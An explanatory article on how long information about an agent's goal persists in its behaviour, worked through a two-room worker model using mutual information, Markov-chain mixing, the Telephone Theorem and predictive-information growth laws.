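# How long information about a goal lasts in an agent's behaviour, and what that says about goals and agency

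## What does it mean for a goal to leave lasting information in behaviour?

Most details of a system's present state soon stop being useful for predicting what it will do, but an agent's goal may stay useful for much longer. If a commuter is standing on a platform at eight in the morning, her exact position is no help in predicting where she will be at noon, but knowing that she is on her way to work helps a great deal, for as long as she keeps to that aim. No single work states the whole idea. Information theory supplies the measurements, and the rest comes from the physics of slow processes, artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in minimal models), ethology (the study of animal behaviour) and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents and goals are).

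### A worker and a wanderer

Suppose a manager tosses a fair coin each morning to assign a worker to room A or room B for the whole day. At each time step, the worker is in the assigned room with probability 0.9 and in the other room with probability 0.1. Given the assignment, her location at each step is independent of her location at every other step. A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through over time, along with its actions if they were recorded. Here it is just a list of rooms, such as A, A, A, B, A. X_t denotes the room she occupies at step t, and the goal variable G denotes the assigned room.

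The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so before anyone has looked into either room, H(G) = 1. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X.

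If a visitor glances in at step t and finds the worker in room A, the odds that the manager assigned her to A are nine to one, which leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits. Finding her in B leaves the same uncertainty, with the odds favouring B. So I(G; X_t) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This calculation doesn't depend on t, so a glance at step 500 gives as much information as a glance at step 1. Two glances together give 0.742 bits about the assignment, not 1.062, because both are evidence about the same coin toss, and no number of glances can give more than the 1 bit that the toss contains. The 0.531 bits is an average over an ensemble, the set of cases with their probabilities over which someone computes the information. Here the ensemble is all the days on which the coin might fall one way or the other.

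Compare a second person in the same two rooms who has no assignment at all. This wanderer starts in A or B with equal chance, and at each step changes room with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays put. His movements form a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier:

P(X_{t+1} = y | X_t = x, all earlier states) = P(x, y)

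After one step he is still in his starting room with probability 0.7. The probability that he is there after t steps is ½(1 + 0.4^t), which gives 0.58 after two steps and 0.505 after five. The information that his starting room provides about his present one shrinks even faster, from 0.119 bits after one step to 0.019 after two and about 0.00008 after five. Before long, each extra step multiplies the remaining information by about 0.16.

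The mixing time of a Markov chain is the time it takes until the starting state makes almost no difference. Mathematicians define it with a distance d(t): take the worst possible starting state, and find the largest gap, over all events, between their probabilities after t steps and their long-run probabilities. Then

t_mix(ε) = the smallest t for which d(t) ≤ ε

For the wanderer, d(t) is ½ × 0.4^t, so he mixes in one step with the customary threshold of one quarter and in five steps with a strict threshold of 0.01. He keeps changing rooms as often as ever, but the statistical connection between where he is and where he began disappears.

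For an observer who has not seen the assignment, the worker's earlier rooms help predict her next one, even when her current room is known. If she is in A now, she will be in A at the next step with probability 0.82. That probability rises to 0.89 if she was also in A one step earlier, and drops to 0.5 if she was in B. Her sequence of rooms alone is therefore not a Markov chain, unlike the wanderer's. Including the assignment in the state gives a Markov chain, but it never mixes because the assignment stays the same all day.

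### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"Lasting information" could refer to any of three measurements on these trajectories, and they do not agree.

| | Worker | Wanderer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal information, I(G; X_t) | 0.531 bits at every step | none, as he has no goal |
| Lagged information, I(X_0; X_t), at lag 1 | 0.320 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Lagged information at lag 5 | 0.320 bits | about 0.00008 bits |
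| Past-future information, for a very long record | 1 bit | 0.119 bits |

Goal information is the mutual information between the goal and either the state or action at a given time or a whole stretch of trajectory. The most recent formal treatment, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig's *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), comes from work on how much power people keep when AI systems act alongside them. It defines "goal revelation" as the mutual information between a person's goal, which stays fixed for a window of time, and the trajectory that follows from the current state. If behaviour does not depend on the goal, goal revelation is zero. The probabilities assigned to the possible goals represent either an observer's uncertainty about which one the person holds or how common each is in a population.

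Goal information measures how well behaviour distinguishes between goals, so an agent can score highly even if it fails at its task. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring an environment so that every goal produces the wrong outcome can leave goal revelation unchanged while reducing the chance of attaining any goal to zero. In a milder case from the two-room example, a worker misreads the rota and spends nine steps in ten in the room she was meant to avoid, but each glance still gives 0.531 bits about her goal to an observer who knows her habit.

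Lagged information is the mutual information between the states of one trajectory at two times a given lag apart. It does not include the goal variable, so it can be computed from the record alone, without knowing what the goals are or whether there are any. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) computes it for English text, a Bach partita and a human chromosome. For the worker, lagged information is 0.320 bits, lower than the goal information of 0.531 bits, because it compares two imperfect signs of the assignment with each other instead of comparing one such sign with the assignment itself. It is also the same at lag 1 and lag 500. This is the pattern to look for if goals leave lasting traces, but lagged information alone does not identify what causes it.

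Past-future information is the mutual information between the whole past of a process and its whole future. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby call it predictive information in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. They argue that most of what an organism takes in over a long period has no predictive value, so isolating the part that does would go a long way towards identifying what matters for behaviour. Others call the same quantity excess entropy. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) lists several other names, including "stored information", and describes it as what is lost by forgetting the past. For the wanderer it equals the lag-1 figure, 0.119 bits, because once his present room is known, the rest of his past does not help predict his future. For the worker it approaches 1 bit, because a long past or a long future almost determines which room the manager assigned, and the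 past and future have nothing else in common.

The third measure, past-future information, has no lag, so it can be large even when nothing lasts long. A slow wanderer who changes room on only one step in a hundred has 0.919 bits of it, nearly as much as the worker. At a lag of ten steps, his lagged information is 0.559 bits, well above hers. At a lag of 500 steps, his has fallen to about a billionth of a bit, while hers is still 0.320 bits. Anyone who watched them for only ten steps would wrongly pick the wanderer as the one with the lasting goal. How long a record must be to reveal a goal therefore depends on how slowly the system would change without one.

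The word "goal" can also cause confusion, because in machine learning it often refers to a state that the system happened to reach. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) study hindsight relabelling, a training method that takes a state from later in a recorded trajectory and treats it as though it had been the target all along. They prove that, when the recorded behaviour is Markovian, the information between an action and such a "goal", given the current state, never increases as the gap between them grows. It strictly falls when paths that began with different actions merge. For example, a robot can put three objects in their places in as many as six orders, all ending in the same arrangement, so the final arrangement is poor evidence about which object the robot moved first.

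This result is compatible with the worker's constant 0.531 bits, although the two look opposed. Zhou and colleagues measure a quantity closely related to lagged information, because their relabelled goal is a later state of the same trajectory. The manager's assignment is in force at every step and affects each one afresh, so a longer gap does not make its effect fade.

### Where the idea comes from

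The idea comes partly from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment. His post *The Telephone Theorem* argues that when information passes through many intermediate steps, only what each step conserves almost perfectly gets through. These steps can be successive moments in time. In a closed box of gas, the positions and speeds of individual molecules soon become useless for prediction, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful indefinitely. An agent's goal may, like the energy of the gas, remain useful for predicting what happens much later.

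The post is about which summaries of the physical world are worth having, so Wentworth does not take that step there. He came closer in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, where he said he had recently begun to think of agents as things that optimise parts of the world far from themselves. But he was discussing what an agent can influence at a distance, not the persistence of its goal.

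The other source is artificial life research. At the University of Hertfordshire, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, added a goal variable to a standard model of an agent that perceives and acts, and kept its value fixed "until the goal is achieved or abandoned". They reasoned that because processing information uses energy (a resting blowfly's retina uses about a tenth of the fly's total), an organism should carry no more information about its goal than its choices require. They call the least information about the goal that will support a given level of performance relevant goal information. They also point out that the mutual information between goal and action measures both how much the agent needs to know about its goal to choose its actions and how much an onlooker can learn about the goal from those actions.

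Van Dijk and colleagues do not assume that the agent contains an explicit representation of its goal. The 0.531 bits measure how the worker's movements vary with her assignment, and the figure would be the same if she had memorised the rota, carried it on a slip of paper, or followed a colleague who had read it.

### Two claims in one

The claim that goals go with lasting information combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an agent's goal still helps to predict its behaviour after other details have stopped helping. The second is the converse, that information persisting in a trajectory is evidence of a goal behind it.

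To test whether goals leave traces in behaviour, an experimenter needs agents whose goals are known or, preferably, whose goals the experimenter can set, as the manager does with the coin. The experimenter then checks whether behaviour at late times still differs according to the goal. This test can fail when two goals call for the same behaviour, because no trajectory can distinguish them, however faithfully the agent pursues either one.

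To test the reverse claim, we start from trajectories in which information lasts and find out what is responsible. The cause need not be a goal, as a variation on the two-room example shows. Suppose we replace the worker with a marble on a tray, and the morning's coin toss decides which way the tray tilts. At every step we shake the tray hard enough that the marble comes to rest in the lower half nine times in ten, wherever it was before. If we measure information about the tilt instead of the assignment, every figure in the worker's column of the table stays the same, even though the marble has no goals.

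Most real systems are harder to judge than a marble. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar by tracking whether the concentration around it is rising or falling. Biologists readily describe the cell as gathering information and pursuing ends, but they model it as an ordinary dynamical system with a few feedback loops. Wentworth knows of no good method for working out from such a model what the cell is trying to do.

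## Why does most information fade with time, and what lets some of it last?

The wanderer and the worker both change rooms all day, but his lagged information almost vanishes within five steps, while hers stays at 0.320 bits. This is because their probabilities of moving from one state to another are different. For a Markov chain, a single number computed from those probabilities gives the rate at which information fades and shows whether some of it will never fade.

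### How fast a chain loses its starting state

If 60% of a large crowd of wanderers are in room A, and half will be there in the long run, room A has an excess of 10 percentage points. One step later the excess is 4 points, then 1.6, then 0.64. Each step multiplies it by 0.4. This factor is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, the square table M whose entry M_ba is the probability that a system in state a will be in state b one step later. The matrix has as many eigenvalues as there are states, counting repeats. The largest is always 1, and it corresponds to the long-run distribution, which stays the same from step to step. The wanderer's two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4.

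Lin and Tegmark use the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, to prove that lagged information falls exponentially when the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that the system can eventually get from any state to any other. Aperiodic rules out a strict rotation such as A, B, A, B. Under these conditions, λ₂ has a magnitude below 1, and the chain approaches the same long-run distribution μ from every starting state.

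The proof begins with the probability that a system in state a will be in state b after t steps. In the typical case, where no eigenvalue repeats, this is

(M^t)_ba = μ_b + λ₂^t A_ba

Here μ_b is the long-run probability of b, and λ₂^t A_ba is the remaining influence of a. A_ba tends to a constant as the contributions of the smaller eigenvalues decay.

The logarithm in mutual information is awkward to handle, so Lin and Tegmark work with a substitute that they call rational mutual information:

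I_R = ⟨P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))⟩ − 1

The angle brackets denote an average over all pairs of states, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance, so I_R is zero when the states at the two times are independent. It is never smaller than the mutual information in natural units, each of which is worth about 1.44 bits. Substituting the expression for M^t gives

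I_R = Σ μ_a μ_b + 2λ₂^t Σ μ_a A_ba + λ₂^(2t) Σ μ_a A_ba²/μ_b − 1

where each sum runs over all pairs of states. The sum of μ_a μ_b is 1, which cancels the −1. The sum of μ_a A_ba is zero, because a starting state that makes some destinations likelier must make others less likely by the same total. That leaves

I_R ≈ C λ₂^(2t)

with C roughly constant at long lags. So the probabilities close in on their long-run values by a factor of λ₂ per step, and the information falls by the square of that factor. For the wanderer, the square of 0.4 is 0.16, the factor by which each extra step multiplied his remaining information.

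Lin and Tegmark treat ordinary mutual information and I_R as equal when the variables are nearly independent, but this leaves out a second-order term of the logarithm. Ordinary mutual information is then about half of I_R. For the wanderer, C is 1, so I_R is 0.0256 after two steps. Half of that is 0.018 bits, very close to the exact figure. The correction changes the constant but not the rate of decay.

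Lin and Tegmark also rule out two possible exceptions to exponential decay. If the second eigenvalue repeats, the information can gain a factor that grows as a power of t, but the exponential decay eventually outweighs it. Letting the next state depend on the last thousand states instead of the last one doesn't help either, because those thousand can be treated as one large state and the same proof applies. Slower, power-law decay needs a different kind of process, such as a recursive grammar.

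### Hidden states

The worker's rooms are not a Markov chain on their own, so this result does not cover them directly. Lin and Tegmark extend it to hidden Markov models, in which an unseen chain Y moves from state to state and produces a visible output X at each step. For the worker, the assignment is the hidden state and the room is the output. Since each output depends only on the hidden state at that moment,

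I(Y_0; Y_t) ≥ I(Y_0; X_t) ≥ I(X_0; X_t)

Visible behaviour therefore cannot keep more information than the hidden chain does. If the hidden chain is irreducible and aperiodic, the information in the behaviour also falls at least exponentially fast.

A visitor who doesn't know about the worker's assignments can still notice that something is hidden by fitting an ordinary Markov chain to the rooms she occupies. She stays in the same room from one step to the next with probability 0.82, so the fitted chain has a second eigenvalue of 0.64. It predicts 0.008 bits of lagged information at lag 5, but the actual figure is 0.320. Lin and Tegmark found a similar failure in text. When they fitted a Markov chain to the single characters of English Wikipedia, the chain's information dropped sharply after about ten characters, while the real text's information declined much more slowly.

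### A goal that never changes

The two conditions matter because a chain that breaks either of them can keep some information for ever. The worker breaks the first. Her full state consists of her assignment and her room, which makes four possible states, and these are the probabilities for the next step:

| Now | Assigned A, in A | Assigned A, in B | Assigned B, in A | Assigned B, in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
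| Assigned A, in either room | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigned B, in either room | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The transition probabilities between the chain's two parts are zero, so the chain is reducible. Each part has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so the whole chain has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0. The extra 1 corresponds to the assignment, because an excess of workers assigned to A never shrinks. The zero eigenvalues correspond to the choice of room under a given assignment, which each worker makes afresh at every step.

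For a reducible chain, Lin and Tegmark divide the lagged information into two amounts. Let Z be the part of the chain in which the system finds itself. Then

I(X_0; X_t) = I(X_0; X_t | Z) + H(Z)

Here X stands for the full state. The conditional information, I(X_0; X_t | Z), decays exponentially if each part is aperiodic, while H(Z) stays constant because the system can never leave its part. For the worker, Z is the assignment, and H(Z) is 1 bit because the manager chooses the room by a coin toss. If the manager always chose room A, H(Z) would be 0. An observer who sees only which rooms the worker occupies learns 0.320 bits about the assignment. If she spent half her time in each room regardless of her orders, the observer would learn nothing about them, even if they were permanent.

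A periodic chain breaks the second condition. For example, if a night watchman switches between two rooms at every step, the chain has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Anyone who knows where he started and counts the steps knows where he is now, so one full bit survives at any lag.

Few assignments are permanent, so suppose the worker's assignment switches to the other room with probability 0.01 at each step, and she then chooses her room according to the new assignment. The chain is now irreducible, with eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0 and 0. An assignment lasts 100 steps on average, but the lagged information in her rooms eventually halves about every 17 steps. It is 0.306 bits at lag 1, 0.040 bits at lag 50, and less than a billionth of a bit at lag 500. Seeing her room at step 50 still gives 0.531 bits about her assignment at that step, but only 0.062 bits about the one she began with, so once goals can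 change, a claim about an agent's goal has to specify the time it refers to.

### The Telephone Theorem

The eigenvalue argument requires the same transition probabilities at every step. *The Telephone Theorem* drops that requirement but gives no rate of decay. Wentworth's model is the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M_0, and the nth player hears M_n. Each player hears only the previous one, so the messages form a Markov chain, even if every player garbles them in a different way.

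The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Passing a message on, or altering it without fresh access to the source, cannot add information about the source:

I(M_0; M_{n+1}) ≤ I(M_0; M_n)

Mutual information never rises from one player to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, possibly at zero, as it does for the wanderer. Once it is very close to its final level, it can lose very little at each further step. So if some information survives a long line of players, the later players must be passing it on almost perfectly.

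Perfect transmission, Wentworth argues, requires a conserved quantity, or in his phrase a "deterministic constraint". The players may mangle every word and still keep the length of the message the same, in which case the length gets through. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023) gives an exact version for variables with finitely many values. It proves that M_n and M_{n+1} contain the same amount of information about M_0 if and only if there are functions f_n and f_{n+1} such that

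- f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability 1, and
- f_n(M_n) is as good a guide to M_0 as the whole of M_n, and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) is as good a guide as the whole of M_{n+1}.

If M_{n+1} carries as much information about M_0 as M_n does, the probabilities P(M_0 | M_n) are a conserved quantity. This can be shown with three people, one who has heard only M_n, one who has heard only M_{n+1}, and one who has heard both. Because the chain is Markov, M_{n+1} adds nothing about M_0 for someone who knows M_n, so the first and third people give M_0 the same probabilities. Because no information has been lost, M_n also adds nothing for someone who knows M_{n+1}, so the second and third people agree too. The first two people therefore agree with each other, which means that P(M_0 | M_n) = P(M_0 | M_{n+1}).

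For the worker with a permanent assignment, M_n is her assignment and her room at step n. The odds on which room she started in depend only on the assignment, so her conserved quantity amounts to the assignment. The watchman changes rooms at every step, but the function f_n can also change from step to step. His conserved quantity is the room he is in on even-numbered steps and the other room on odd-numbered steps.

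The chain must include everything through which the past affects the future. Suppose every worker eats lunch in the canteen. At noon a worker's location contains no information about her assignment, but an hour later the room she is in again provides 0.531 bits. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because her location is only part of the state. Her brain or the rota on the wall stored the assignment in the meantime. The same reasoning applies if we replace M_0, at the start of the chain, with a goal. If late behaviour still depends on an earlier goal, something in the agent or its surroundings must have kept information about that goal, though the theorem does not identify what.

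### Survival without perfect copying

Information can also survive when no step preserves anything exactly. Wentworth's example begins with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. She then cuts two pieces to match each of those, and so on, so that there are 2^n pieces after n rounds. If each cut has an error with standard deviation σ, the average length after n rounds differs from the original length by an error with standard deviation

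σ √(1 − 1/2^n)

This never exceeds σ, however many rounds follow. Every piece is a flawed copy of a flawed copy, but the errors are independent, so they increasingly cancel in the average. The average still changes in every round, but by less each time, so it is conserved only in the limit.

Later steps can be more reliable than earlier ones because the information is copied redundantly, or because a single variable becomes harder to change. Suppose the worker's assignment switches with probability 0.1 at the first step, 0.01 at the second, 0.001 at the third, and so on. A switch is possible at every step, but the information her current assignment gives about the original one settles at 0.50 bits instead of dropping to zero.

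### How much the theorem establishes

Lang, who made the theorem precise, wrote in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem* that the mathematics was close to tautological, though he found it interesting and the proof not trivial. By definition, P(M_0 | M_n) contains all the information M_n carries about M_0. The rest of the theorem amounts to observing that these probabilities stop changing once no more information is being lost. A useful result would identify something like the temperature of a gas, and Lang wrote that he had no idea how to find such quantities in general systems. This objection seems right, and it limits the theorem's use in studying goals. The theorem implies that a lasting trace has a carrier, but gives no method for finding the carrier or for deciding whether it should be called a goal.

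In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan proved a version of the theorem that covers continuous variables and the gradual convergence of the string example. They warn against two common misreadings in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. The quantity may be conserved exactly only in the limit, as with the string. It also need not be a small or simple summary, although Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as if it were. For example, if a conjuror repeats a perfect riffle shuffle, the deck looks thoroughly mixed, but anyone who knows the shuffle can reverse it, so the conserved quantity is the entire original order of the cards, about 226 bits.

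Information is therefore lost only when there is noise or an observer who knows the state imprecisely, however complicated the movement. Wentworth traces the idea to chaos, in which tiny uncertainties grow until they overwhelm the forecast. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021), he gives the example of butterflies that can alter a hurricane's course by flapping their wings. Uncertainty about the wings wipes out most long-range information about the hurricane's path. In a chaotic system, he writes, anything that is not conserved behaves as if it were random.

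In the same post, Wentworth claims that the theorem extends a method from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the bulk behaviour of matter from the statistics of its particles. Physicists already use conserved quantities to predict a gas's state much later. Wentworth wants to use them in any direction, including outwards through space, as when heat from a toaster passes through successive layers of air. A commenter asked whether time and space could be treated alike, and suggested dividing time into past and future and asking how one constrains the other, as is usual for dynamical systems. Wentworth replied that the laws of physics are local in both time and space. He preferred to start from causal networks, diagrams of which variables directly affect which others, because dynamical systems have no built-in notion of spatial distance. He added that a bare network leaves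 out symmetries, such as the laws staying the same over time.

That omission matters for the persistence of goals. The Telephone Theorem needs only a sequence of layers, each of which screens off the ones before it, and the layers can be arranged in space as well as time. But a decay rate like the wanderer's 0.16 per step comes from applying the same matrix repeatedly. If the rules differ from layer to layer, information may fade quickly, slowly or not at all, and no single eigenvalue describes the change.

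A more serious difficulty is that the theorem concerns an infinite limit. Jenner and colleagues point out that the speed of a rotating gear is useful information to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. Noise also erases information over long stretches of time, including information about most goals. The commuter's aim predicts where she will be at noon but not where she will be in thirty years, so in the infinite limit it counts as lost. The appendix suggests looking instead for plateaus, stretches of time over which information about the starting state hardly falls. This idea is more promising for goals because it measures how long information lasts relative to everything else in the system.

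### Never fading and fading slowly

A short series of observations can hardly distinguish an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which preserves information for ever, from one of 0.9998, which does not. If the worker's assignment switched with probability 0.0001 per step, the lagged information in her rooms would be 0.313 bits at lag 50, compared with 0.320 for a permanent assignment. The difference becomes obvious only at lags of thousands of steps. At lag 10,000, only 0.005 bits would remain if the assignment could switch.

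Information can fade slowly even in a system without a goal. For example, a microscopic bead in a liquid might rest in one of two identical wells separated by a high ridge, while the liquid's molecules constantly jostle it. In a simplified model, each well has a left and a right half, and at every step the bead is equally likely to end up in either half of its well. Once in 10,000 steps, on average, an unusually strong series of collisions carries it over the ridge.

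The bead has four possible positions, so its exact position at the start is worth 2 bits. One of those bits, the half of the well, is useless a single step later. The other, the choice of well, lasts far longer:

| Lag | Worker, permanent assignment | Worker, assignment switches 1 step in 100 | Bead, crosses 1 step in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 bits | 0.306 bits | 0.999 bits |
| 50 | 0.320 bits | 0.040 bits | 0.955 bits |
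| 500 | 0.320 bits | below a billionth of a bit | 0.724 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.320 bits | effectively zero | 0.013 bits |

This is the kind of plateau the appendix describes, with a sharp initial loss followed by hundreds of steps with little change. The bead's lagged information drops below that of the worker with the permanent assignment only when the positions compared are more than 2,200 steps apart.

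The bead's eigenvalues are 1, 0.9998, 0 and 0. If the ridge were low enough for the bead to cross it once every 100 steps on average, they would be 1, 0.98, 0 and 0, the same as those of the worker whose assignment switches at that rate. If the ridge were too high to cross, the chain would be reducible, with eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0, and you could always tell from the bead's position which well it started in.

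## Why does a fixed goal carry no measurable information unless goals vary?

The one bit that survives in the worker's behaviour comes from the manager's coin. Suppose the manager stops tossing it and sends everyone to room A. The workers follow their orders as closely as before, but the goal variable G now has a single value with probability 1, so its entropy is

H(G) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and a fixed goal has zero entropy. I(G; X) is therefore zero for any X, whether it is a single glimpse of a worker or a film of her entire career. Her orders still keep her in room A nine steps in ten, but her behaviour cannot reduce uncertainty about them because there is none.

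Lagged information is also zero. Once a worker's assignment is fixed, her steps are independent, so knowing her room at one step doesn't help predict her room at another.

If we pool equal numbers of workers sent to A and workers sent to B and look at each worker twice, we find her in A both times in 41% of cases, the average of 81% for those sent to A and 1% for those sent to B. We find her in B both times in another 41%, and in different rooms in 18%. Without the first look, she is equally likely to be in either room at the second, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. After the first look, the chance of finding her in the same room is 0.82, which leaves 0.680 bits. The first look therefore removes 0.320 bits of uncertainty, whatever the lag. Each worker's steps are still independent of one another, so the first look helps only because it suggests where she was sent.

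*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) gives the standard terms for this situation. A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic if it does not break down into separate ergodic parts. The pool is stationary but not ergodic, because it breaks down into workers sent to A and workers sent to B. A long enough record of an ergodic process shows all of its statistics, but a record of one worker, even a million steps long, never shows how the other kind behaves. Lagged information estimated from that one record would be close to zero.

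### Splitting past-future information

Past-future information divides neatly into a part that exists within each kind of worker and a part that comes from pooling them. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, write Θ for a parameter that stays fixed throughout a record but may differ between records. Then

I(past; future) = I(past; future | Θ) + I(past; future; Θ)

The first term is what the past reveals about the future to someone who already knows Θ. The second is the part due to Θ itself:

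I(past; future; Θ) = H(Θ) + H(Θ | past and future) − H(Θ | past) − H(Θ | future)

For the worker, Θ is her assignment, which has 1 bit of uncertainty before any glance. One glance reduces that to 0.469 bits, and two glances reduce it to 0.258. If the past and the future are one glance each, the second term is 1 + 0.258 − 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.320 bits. The first term is zero, so all of the information comes from differences in assignment.

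Both terms can be positive. Suppose we pool records from equal numbers of two kinds of wanderer, one that changes room on 30% of steps and one that does so on 1%. If we know which kind we are watching, the past gives 0.119 bits of information about the future for the first kind and 0.919 for the second, an average of 0.519. We can also identify the kind from a long record, which adds 1 bit, for a total of 1.519. Neither kind has a goal. The extra bit comes from the difference in how often they change room, and any other property that is fixed within each record but differs between records could add information in the same way.

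### A coin of unknown bias

In Crutchfield and Marzen's main example, a coin's probability of heads, p, is itself random. Each run of tosses continues indefinitely with the same p, and each new run gets a new value. Earlier tosses help predict later ones only for someone who doesn't know p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first, one toss of heads raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. On average, one toss provides 0.08 bits of information about the next.

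The worker is also a coin of unknown bias, except that only two biases are possible, a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of being in room A. This makes a large difference in long records:

| Length of past and of future | Past-future information, worker | Past-future information, coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 observation each | 0.320 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 each | 0.995 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 100 each | 1.000 bits | 2.25 bits |
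| 1,000 each | 1.000 bits | 3.88 bits |

The worker's figure stops at 1 bit because the part due to Θ can't exceed H(Θ), the total uncertainty about her assignment. If the manager chose among eight rooms with equal probability, the limit would be 3 bits. With any finite set of goals, the limit is H(G). The coin has no such limit, because p can take infinitely many values and a longer record always narrows down its value further.

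The rate of growth follows from how quickly estimates improve. In well-behaved cases, the typical error in estimating a parameter from M observations is proportional to 1/√M. Four times as many observations halve the error, and halving the error is worth one bit, so M observations give about ½ log₂ M bits about the parameter, plus a constant. For K parameters the figure is (K/2) log₂ M. The part of past-future information due to Θ is what the past reveals about the parameters, plus what the future reveals about them, minus what the two reveal together. With a past of M observations and a future of N, this gives Crutchfield and Marzen's growth law:

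I(past; future) ≈ (K/2) log₂ M + (K/2) log₂ N − (K/2) log₂ (M + N) = (K/2) log₂ [MN/(M + N)]

The law omits constants and holds when the first term of the decomposition stays finite. If the future is infinitely long, the expression becomes (K/2) log₂ M, so doubling the length of the past adds half a bit per parameter.

Goals can also have continuous parameters. Suppose the manager tells each worker to stay near a spot on a warehouse floor. The spot has two coordinates, so K is 2, and doubling the length of the record adds about one bit of information. But if the floor is ten metres square and the manager picks spots to the nearest centimetre, there are only a million possibilities, so the information can't exceed about 19.9 bits. Logarithmic growth may therefore come from a large but finite set of goals that the record is still too short to tell apart.

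### Learning, or the way the process was built?

Bialek and colleagues had already derived the logarithmic law by a longer route, and they interpreted it as a measure of learning. Someone who has seen N tosses of the coin needs slightly more bits, on average, to record the next toss than someone who knows the bias. They call this excess a learning curve and show that it equals the rate at which past-future information grows. After 100 tosses it is about 0.007 bits per toss. The factor K is the number of parameters to learn. Bialek and colleagues propose the growing part of past-future information as the proper measure of a process's complexity, and they note that this part would be absent if the parameters did not vary, since there would be nothing to learn.

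The same reading connects past-future information to goal information. In an earlier paper, *Predictive Information*, Bialek and Tishby state that such data give as much information about the future as about the underlying model. For the worker, the model is her assignment. One glance gives 0.531 bits about it, and therefore also 0.531 bits about her whole future.

Crutchfield and Marzen accept the formula but object to treating it as a general principle of learning. They argue that past-future information grows because of how the process was built. In their example, every coin is memoryless, and the only memory comes from selecting a bias and holding it fixed. They apply the objection to one of Bialek and colleagues' simulations, which used chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. As the observed stretch lengthened, past-future information stayed constant if the coupling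 between neighbouring spins had the same strength throughout, but grew logarithmically if the programmers drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins. Crutchfield and Marzen attribute the growth to this redrawing and argue that it must stop by the time a stretch reaches 400,000 spins.

For goals, this objection is persuasive. The worker behaves the same way whether the manager flips a coin or sends everyone to A, so the extra bit with the coin comes from the manager's practice. The objection doesn't refute the learning interpretation, because a newcomer who doesn't know the assignment still learns it by watching. But what the newcomer can learn depends on what the manager might have chosen.

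Growth in past-future information also does not prove that some parameter varies. Crutchfield and Marzen point out that this information grows logarithmically in some ergodic processes, including systems at the onset of chaos. Bialek and colleagues note that a physicist can sometimes describe a chain of spins in a magnet either as a system in which distant spins influence one another or as one in which every spin responds to a shared field of unknown strength. Only the second description has a hidden parameter, yet both give the same past-future information. Similarly, a list of the rooms a worker visited may not be enough to tell whether she has an assignment at all.

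### Where the variation can come from

The most obvious source is a population of agents with different goals. The number of bits then depends on how common each goal is, even if every agent responds to its own goal in the same way:

| Share of workers sent to A | H(G) | Goal information in one glance | Lagged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits |
| 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits | 0.091 bits |
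| 99% | 0.081 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Agents also differ in ways that have nothing to do with their goals. If some workers like the window in room A, that preference will produce lasting lagged information even when all the workers have the same orders. Stable differences between individual flies can have the same effect in recordings of their movement. Comparing many days for one worker avoids this problem, because her tastes stay roughly the same while the coin changes her assignment. But it creates another problem, because anything else that varies from day to day, such as the weather, may also affect where she goes.

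A goal can also change within a single record. If the worker's assignment switches from time to time, one long record contains many stretches under each assignment, so an observer can estimate the lagged information from that record alone. When the assignment switches like this, the information fades as the lag grows. But if her assignment never changes, an observer can't learn from her record what she would do under a different one.

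The variation may exist only in an observer's mind. A visitor who thinks the two assignments equally likely gains 0.531 bits on average from a glance at the worker. If the visitor has heard that nine workers in ten go to A, the expected gain is 0.211 bits. The manager, who has read the rota, gains nothing from the same glance. All three values are correct because they depend on what the observer already knows.

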